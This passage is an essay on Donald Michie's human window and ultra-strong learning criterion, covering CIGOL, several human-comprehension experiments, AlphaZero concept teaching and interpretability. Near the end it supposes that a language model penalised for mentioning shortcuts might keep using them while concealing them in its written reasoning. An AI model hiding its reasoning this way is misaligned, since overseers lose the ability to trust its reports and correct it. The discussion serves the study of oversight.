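Their plan was for a machine to construct the missing concepts and then teach them to experts. This could work only if the experts could understand concepts they had not found themselves. Many people can follow mathematical proofs they could never have discovered, but nobody had shown that experts could do the same with concepts for playing queen against two bishops.

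### One set of rules for machine and reader

In *Automating the synthesis of expert knowledge*, Michie (1984) had already described a way to generate programs "guaranteed analysable and executable by machine and human brain alike". These are the two sides of the human window. The 1988 report calls this requirement the "principle of symmetry", which it credits to M. Sergot. Under this principle, the computer should run the same rules that the person reads.

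In Shapiro's work, people had supplied the concepts that such rules need, but for an ultra-complex domain the machine would have to invent its own. Stephen Muggleton, who worked with Michie at the Turing Institute, wrote two programs to do this. DUCE looks for ways to rewrite a set of rules with fewer symbols. If a new intermediate term would shorten the rules, it asks the user to name or reject the term. CIGOL ("logic" spelled backwards) does the same in a richer language that can express relations between things.

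CIGOL works by inverse resolution. A logic program uses resolution to derive particular conclusions from general rules. For example, it can use the rule that kings may not stand next to each other, and the fact that two squares are neighbours, to conclude that a position with kings on those squares is illegal. CIGOL starts with illegal positions and searches for rules and facts that would imply they are illegal.

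Michie and Hayes-Michie did not try it on queen against two bishops. They began at what they called the "easy" end, with the question of whether a position with king and rook against king is legal when White is to move. It is illegal if two pieces share a square, if the kings are adjacent, or if Black is in check. About a third of the 262,144 possible placements are illegal. The report reproduces part of a session:

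1. The user enters an illegal position, with the white king on c4, the rook on h1 and the black king on d5. CIGOL cannot generalise from one example.
2. The user enters a second illegal position, in which both kings stand one rank higher, on c5 and d6.
3. CIGOL suggests ignoring the ranks, so that any position with the white king on the c-file, the black king on the d-file and the rook on h1 would be illegal. The user rejects this, because the kings could be far apart.
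4. CIGOL suggests instead that such a position is illegal when the ranks of the two kings stand in a new relation, p39, which holds between 4 and 5 and between 5 and 6. It asks for a name, and the user types "adjacent".

Under the resulting rule, a position with the pieces on those files and the rook on h1 is illegal if the kings' ranks are adjacent. A person can read the rule easily but may read too much into it, because the program attaches no meaning to the word "adjacent". At this stage its definition covers only two pairs of numbers, each in one order, and doesn't include 5 and 4, or 6 and 7. Michie and Hayes-Michie acknowledged that the definition was partial, and remarked that in another subject the user might have called the same relation "successor". That name fits the two pairs just as well.

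They also wrote that the method ensured correct and comprehensible rules, because an oracle approved every new concept. In this session the oracle was the user, who already knew the answer. Queen against two bishops would need two sorts of approval. A database could show whether a proposed rule was always true, but not whether a new relation made sense as a chess idea. A master could recognise a familiar idea but might miss a new one, as the third correspondent feared. When the group automated the approvals by accepting every suggestion, incorrect generalisations usually got into the rules.

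The report's conclusion, that the work had "forced an entrance to territory new to computer science", is therefore much stronger than its evidence. Muggleton (1991) was more careful in *Inductive Logic Programming*. The title refers to the new field of machine learning that produces hypotheses as logical rules. He wrote that programs like DUCE had invented concepts on large problems, but that no program with the richer language of CIGOL had yet done so.

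### Weak, strong and ultra-strong

Michie proposed three criteria for machine learning programs in a 1988 conference paper, *Machine Learning in the Next Five Years*. The weak criterion requires a program to perform better as it receives more data. The strong criterion also requires it to state what it has learned in symbolic form. The ultra-strong criterion further requires it to teach a person what it has learned, so that the person's own performance improves.

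The strong criterion is less demanding than the human window, since even an opaque ID3 tree is symbolic. The ultra-strong criterion adds the missing requirement, that comprehensibility be measured in readers. To meet it, Shapiro would have had to give his rules to other people and test how well they then played.

People who study the rules a program has learned will probably do better than they did before, but they might have improved as much by studying the examples it learned from. In *Ultra-Strong Machine Learning* (2018), Muggleton, Schmid and colleagues interpret Michie's criterion as requiring a person to perform better than someone "studying the training data alone". *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) also attributes this comparison to Michie, and the similarly titled *Ultra Strong Machine Learning* (2025) includes it in the definition.

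Other accounts of Michie's ultra-strong criterion leave out the comparison with people who see only the examples. Ai (2020), in *Beneficial and Harmful Explanatory Machine Learning*, requires only a measurable increase in human performance after people receive the learned theory. *Learning to Play* (2026), a book on games and reinforcement learning, says only that the system should be able to teach its hypothesis to a human. Even the slides for a talk by Muggleton and colleagues define Michie's criterion as an increase in human performance after study of the machine's hypotheses. The comparison appears later, as the last of five hypotheses the researchers set out to test.

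These are all paraphrases, so they do not settle what Michie wrote. They agree that a person has to perform better after being taught. The slides suggest that the later researchers introduced the comparison with the data alone to make this testable, and their paper uses it to examine whether a learned hypothesis is "operationally effective". This evidence is not enough to credit Michie with the comparison.

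The idea was familiar in his circle. In the paper on his chess contests, Roycroft described a packing puzzle and suggested testing a strategy for it on two groups of students, only one of which would be told the strategy. Michie and Hayes-Michie planned to see whether teenagers who did not know chess could work out the concept of a legal position from examples. The first proposal had a control group and the second would have measured learning from data alone, but neither included the full comparison with machine-learned rules.

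Under the stricter version of the criterion, Roycroft's second contest was only half of an experiment, because he studied the machine's data and formed the concepts himself. A full test would also have needed a program that produced something like the box, and a comparable player who learned the ending from it.

### Solutions that nobody can grasp

On 31 May 1989, Michie lectured on brute force in chess and science in Edmonton, where the world computer chess championship was ending. The abstract of Michie (1989) is a list of topics, from the chess computer Deep Thought to the prediction of protein structure, and includes "machine strategies not necessarily explainable" and "limits to graspability of solutions". He had already accepted that a task might have no human window. In the lecture he extended this worry from chess to science, where people expect a solution to add to their understanding.

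Michie still kept the idea of the window. In 1991 the journal column *Contemporary Systems and Cybernetics* drew attention to his new article, *Machine Intelligence and the Human Window*.

If some good strategies have no explanation that people can grasp, machines will not always be able to teach what they find. Michie's demand can still be a condition on how people use machines. By his own argument about supervision, a critical system should not depend on a strategy that its supervisors cannot follow, even if no better strategy exists. Meeting the demand can therefore sacrifice more performance than Shapiro's experiments suggested.

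Protein prediction shows why the condition need not apply everywhere. A laboratory can compare a predicted structure with measurements, so a biologist can use a correct prediction without knowing how the program reached it. Partial explanations are possible too. Muggleton reported a rule, learned by a later program called Golem, that predicts whether a position in a protein belongs to a helix, partly from how strongly the amino acids there and nearby repel water. A biochemist can read and dispute that rule, although people had supplied its concepts. The operators of a nuclear warning system cannot test an alarm in a laboratory before they act on it, so Michie's objection to an unexplained answer still mostly applies there.

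## Tests of the criterion and the interpretability debate, 2018 to 2026

Michie proposed the ultra-strong criterion in 1988, but nobody seems to have tested it on people until Muggleton and colleagues, who knew of no earlier attempt, reported a test in 2018. They defined a program's comprehensibility, for a given group of people, as the average accuracy with which members of the group can apply it to new cases after studying it briefly. Shapiro had graded his own rules for readability, but under this definition the grade depends on how accurately readers apply the rules.

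### A family tree disguised as chemistry

In a preliminary experiment, 78 cognitive science students at the University of Osnabrück read short logic programs for family relations and answered seven questions on each. Some students saw meaningless symbols in place of words like "father". Students who could say which relation a program described did better. For "ancestor", which is defined in terms of itself, those who named the relation correctly averaged 5.75 out of 7, while those who named it wrongly averaged 3.08. The researchers noted that answering well might instead have helped students find the name.

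Adding an invented concept, of the kind DUCE and CIGOL produced, helped students little. A term for "parent" shortens the definition of "great-grandparent" from eight rules to three, but it raised scores only for students who saw meaningless symbols and had to name the relation last, and that effect was not quite significant (p = 0.09).

The main experiment had 43 students and again used the grandparent relation, now presented as a fictitious chemistry problem. Metagol, an inductive logic programming system, learned the relation from a few positive and negative examples. One group of 22 students studied the same examples and tried to find the rule. Thirteen wrote down an answer, and one was correct. The group then took a test, read Metagol's rules and took a second test. The other 21 students did an unrelated task instead, then read the rules.

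| Group | Material studied before the test | Mean score out of 7 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| First group | Examples only | 1.76 |
| First group, second test | Examples, then the learned rules | 5.24 |
| Second group | The learned rules | 4.33 |

The first group's improvement is large, but it mixes the effect of the rules with that of practice. Comparing each group's first test is fairer and gives a difference of 2.57 points, or about 1.15 standard deviations. This comparison leaves out the student who found the rule unaided, but including that student's full marks raises the first group's mean on its first test only to 2.0.

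This result meets even the strict version of Michie's criterion, which makes the comparison with people who see only the data. The case was not demanding, though, because the students could already read Prolog, the language of the rules, and had known the relation since childhood. Five of the seven questions had yes-or-no answers, so guessing on those would have earned 2.5 points on average. The students with only examples scored less than that, which suggests that some had given up.

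### When a learned rule does harm

Ai and colleagues asked whether a correct rule could make people worse at a task. They used the Island Game, which is equivalent to noughts and crosses. Players take turns to occupy nine territories on three islands, and win by holding a whole island or three territories with the same resource. A program called MIPlain learned how the first player can win in one, two or three moves. Its rule for winning in two is to make a move that leaves you with two pairs and your opponent with none. A pair is two territories that one player holds in a winning set of three, with the third still free. Your opponent can block only one pair, so you needn't examine every reply.

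The researchers defined the explanatory effect of a learned theory as

*E*<sub>ex</sub> = *C*<sub>ex</sub> − *C*

where *C*<sub>ex</sub> is the average accuracy of people who studied an explanation of the theory, and *C* that of people who studied only the examples. A negative value means that the explanation did harm. They conjectured that a theory helps only inside a "cognitive window" with two bounds:

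1. *E*<sub>ex</sub> < 0 if |*S*| > *B*. Here |*S*| is the number of possible programs among which a learner would have to search, and *B* is the largest number the group can manage.
2. *E*<sub>ex</sub> ≤ 0 if *Cog* ≥ *CogP*. Here *Cog* is the mental cost of applying the theory to a question, and *CogP* the cost of answering it with only the most basic concepts of the game.

The first limit is *B* = *m*<sup>*n*</sup>*p*<sup>(1+*j*)*n*</sup>, where *m* is the number of templates for a rule, *p* the number of basic concepts, *j* the most conditions a rule may have, and *n* the most rules that everyone in the group can understand. MIPlain had four templates, two concepts and at most two conditions per rule. The limit is 4<sup>2</sup> × 2<sup>6</sup> = 1,024 possible programs for a group that can understand two rules, and about a million for a group that can understand four. The strategy for winning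 in three moves takes seven rules, which gives about 34 billion possible programs.

The second bound uses the total length of everything a program evaluates on the way to an answer. A variable counts as 1, a constant as its number of characters, and a statement as 1 plus the total for its parts. Finding a legal move in noughts and crosses comes to 34 by this count.

The two bounds roughly match the two sides of Michie's human window, since one concerns understanding a rule and the other carrying it out. The second bound also compares the effort of using the rule with the effort of solving the problem without it, so a rule that a person can easily follow is still useless if the problem is easier to solve directly.

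The main trial recruited 90 people online. The analysis covered the 58 with middling scores on a first test. Of these, 29 taught themselves from examples, and the other 29 also received explanations in words and pictures.

| Positions | Prediction | Result with explanations |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Win in one move | No benefit, since the rule saves no effort | No benefit |
| Win in two moves | Benefit possible | Better than self-teaching (p = 0.028) |
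| Win in three moves | Harm, since the strategy is too long | Scores fell (p = 0.005) |

The pattern fits the conjecture well, but the researchers took the limits of two and four rules from what participants in the same study wrote about their strategies, so the first bound explains the results only after the fact. They reported p-values rather than standardised effect sizes, and the benefit for two-move wins would not be significant after a standard correction for testing three kinds of position. A student sample ended with two people in one group and seven in the other, too few to support a conclusion. Three earlier trials with ordinary noughts and crosses had found no consistent effect, perhaps because the adults already knew the game.

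The harm still matters for Michie's argument because MIPlain's strategy was correct and in symbolic form, so it met his strong criterion, yet people did worse after studying it. One remedy is to teach in smaller steps. In *Explanatory machine learning for sequential human teaching*, Ai, Langer and colleagues (2022) taught people with no programming background to merge two ordered lists before asking them to sort a list. They sorted better than people who did the tasks in the opposite order, and some rediscovered the strategy of dividing a list and merging the parts. Shapiro had split his chess endings into subproblems for much the same reason.

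### Explanations written by language models

In the game and sorting studies, people had written the templates that turned learned rules into readable explanations. *Ultra Strong Machine Learning* (2025) describes an attempt to automate that step. An inductive logic programming system learned a strategy for finding the faulty part of an electrical circuit, and language models then explained it in plain English. The best first test comes closest to halving the number of parts that could be faulty. With eight such parts, a test that splits them four and four yields one bit of information, while one that separates one from the other seven yields about 0.54. Quinlan's ID3 used the same kind of calculation to choose its questions.

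The analysis included 144 of the 150 people recruited online. Forty taught themselves, 62 read the language models' explanations, and 42 read short explanations by human experts. All trained on circuits and were then tested on circuits, blocked water pipes and the search for a number in an ordered list. The kind of explanation made no significant difference in any of the three tests (p = 0.32, 0.85 and 0.41) and accounted for less than two per cent of the variation in people's ranks.

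The researchers then looked separately at the 56 people who had done well on their first trial. On circuits, those given the expert explanations scored 1.08 standard deviations higher than the self-taught and 0.97 higher than those who read the language models' text. The second difference must come from the wording, because both groups saw the same kind of highlighting on the diagrams. The analysis was exploratory and compared small groups selected on a single trial, so it needs repeating.

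The language models used as judges rated the automatic explanations higher than the handmade ones from earlier studies. Their ratings favoured depth and detail, whereas the experts had written little more than the rule for choosing a test. The models dated from early 2025, and newer ones may well write better explanations, but a high rating from another model would be poor evidence of this.

### AlphaZero's lessons for grandmasters

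The chess table that Berliner and Day had wanted to learn from contained no concepts, but AlphaZero, a chess program that Google DeepMind trained through self-play, might contain some. *Learning to Play* classes AlphaGo, AlphaZero's predecessor, as meeting only Michie's weak criterion, because it improved with data but offered no explanations. In *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023) tried to find concepts inside AlphaZero and teach them to people. They did not cite Michie, but their experiment is close to the one his criterion calls for.

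AlphaZero's neural network converts each chess position into a long list of numbers. The researchers looked for concepts in these numbers in three steps:

1. They compared the numbers along a line of play that AlphaZero preferred with those along inferior lines. An optimisation procedure then found a direction, or vector, that separated the two while using as few of the numbers as possible. Each vector was a candidate concept.
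2. They tested whether the concept could be taught. They took positions in which it was especially strong and trained an earlier, weaker version of AlphaZero to choose the finished version's moves there. They kept the concept only if this student then did better in other positions of the same kind. This step removed 97.6 per cent of the candidates.
3. They tested for novelty by checking whether patterns from AlphaZero's own games reproduced the vector better than patterns from human games. This removed 27.1 per cent of the rest.

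About 17 of every thousand candidates survived. The second step used a neural network as the pupil, so it could not show whether a person would understand a concept.

Four top grandmasters were therefore tested. They chose moves in positions that illustrated the surviving concepts, studied AlphaZero's play in those positions, and then tried new positions based on the same concepts. Their scores rose from 0 to 42 per cent, from 33 to 58, from 25 to 42 and from 38 to 44. These percentages are consistent with 12 positions per round for three of the players and 16 for the fourth. If so, the fourth player got one more position right in the final round than in the first, and the group's total rose from 13 correct out of 52 to 24.

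All four grandmasters improved, so the study meets the looser version of the criterion, which only requires people to do better after being taught, but not the stricter version. No untaught grandmasters took both rounds, so practice or an easier second set could account for some of the gain. A better comparison group than untaught grandmasters would have been grandmasters who studied the same number of AlphaZero positions chosen at random, which would have shown whether the search for concepts contributed anything.

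The strong criterion, on which the ultra-strong one builds, is also a problem, because AlphaZero's concepts remained vectors and the grandmasters saw only positions and moves. Like Roycroft, they had to work out the ideas for themselves, although they had the advantage of examples picked to illustrate one idea at a time.

### An explanation that is not the program

Shapiro's decision trees produced both the verdict and the explanation, as Michie's principle of symmetry later required. The explanation could be a poor reason for a correct verdict, but it always accurately described what the program had tested.

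A neural network has no readable rules of this kind, so any explanation of it must be produced separately and may be inaccurate. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to work out from a network's internal numbers which concepts and procedures it uses. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists*, a survey by Ross King, calls this an unsolved problem for networks with billions of parameters.

The 2025 circuit study shows that an explanation can easily be wrong even when the program is readable. For one of the three teaching tasks, the judging models gave high ratings to several explanations that ignored the structure of the circuit. The researchers could reject these because they had the logic program to compare them with, but nobody has a readable program like that for a large neural network.

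The reasoning that a language model writes out before it answers may leave out something that affected the answer, so reading it may not be enough to understand how the model reached that answer. Training could make this problem worse, since a model penalised for mentioning shortcuts might keep using them without mentioning them.

The ultra-strong criterion may not detect an unfaithful explanation. It measures how well people perform the task, and they may improve by learning a useful story that has little to do with how the machine works. The third correspondent in Michie and Hayes-Michie's survey had suggested this possibility by writing of patterns "real or imaginary". Such an explanation does no harm if the aim is to teach chess. But a supervisor has to know when to overrule the machine, and a grandmaster who has learned from AlphaZero may be no better at predicting its mistakes. Michie's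 argument about safety therefore also requires testing whether people who have read an explanation can tell the machine's good decisions from its bad ones.

### Understanding, testing and proof

The obvious objection is that supervisors need reliable results, which they can get by testing a system without understanding it. Queloz and Beckmann's account of understanding in *Why We Care About Understanding* (2026) partly supports this objection. They argue that people value understanding in one another as a sign of robust competence, the ability to succeed in unfamiliar conditions as well as routine ones. Such competence is hard to observe directly, so people look for understanding when they decide whom to trust and whom to learn from. On this view, people would not need that sign from a machine they could test in every situation. A correct endgame database comes close to being such a machine,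 because it covers every position.

Few systems outside chess can be tested so completely. Queloz and Beckmann point out that a record of past success usually covers only a small part of what might happen, and often only routine conditions. King adds that a network may predict accurately because it has found a real cause, a stable correlation that nobody can explain, or an accident of its training data. Tests on more data of the same kind may not distinguish between these. Testing is therefore weakest for rare emergencies, the cases in which Michie most wanted readable reasons.

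Queloz and Beckmann also explain why such reasons don't appear by themselves. People compress what they know into a few principles partly because they have to demonstrate it and pass it on. A system trained only to predict doesn't have to do either, so they expect what it learns to be accurate but illegible. Van Emden and Vellino had hoped that the cost of computing would lead designers to human concepts. If Queloz and Beckmann are right, those concepts come from the need to communicate, which designers would have to build in.

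Making a program's answers easier to understand need not always reduce performance. In *Unpacking Interpretability*, Pegler, Jäkel and colleagues (2026) showed 73 people pairs of equally good ways to pack items into bins and asked which was easier to understand. People preferred orderly displays, bins with simple contents, and solutions close to what a simple packing rule would produce. A program could use such preferences to choose among equally good answers. The researchers recorded opinions but did not test whether people could do more with the solutions they preferred.

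Proof is a stronger alternative to understanding than testing is, because it covers every case. If a machine's proof is correct, its conclusion holds even if nobody knows how the machine found the proof.

People may still want to know why the conclusion is true, and a machine's proof may be too long or intricate for them to understand why. A mathematician who simplifies such a proof makes the reasons easier for others to follow, and one who strengthens the result has probably understood it. Strengthening the result would still be only suggestive evidence of ultra-strong learning, unless somebody also measured what mathematicians could do without the machine's proof.

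A proof also guarantees only what it states, so a control program can provably follow its specification even if the specification leaves out a dangerous situation. Shapiro's readable rules had exposed a similar oversight in a chess database.

King wants to apply Michie's criterion to research itself. He proposes ultra-strong learning as a central objective for AI scientists, machines that form hypotheses, test them by experiment and revise them. The test would be whether scientists taught by such a machine can do things they could not do before. Used alongside accuracy, it would show whether a discovery had added to what people can do for themselves, but on its own it would give no credit for a correct proof or an effective drug from which nobody learned anything. It would be hard to apply at the frontier of a subject, because a fair trial needs a comparison group of similar experts who have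 not been taught, and only a handful of people in the world may be able to take part.
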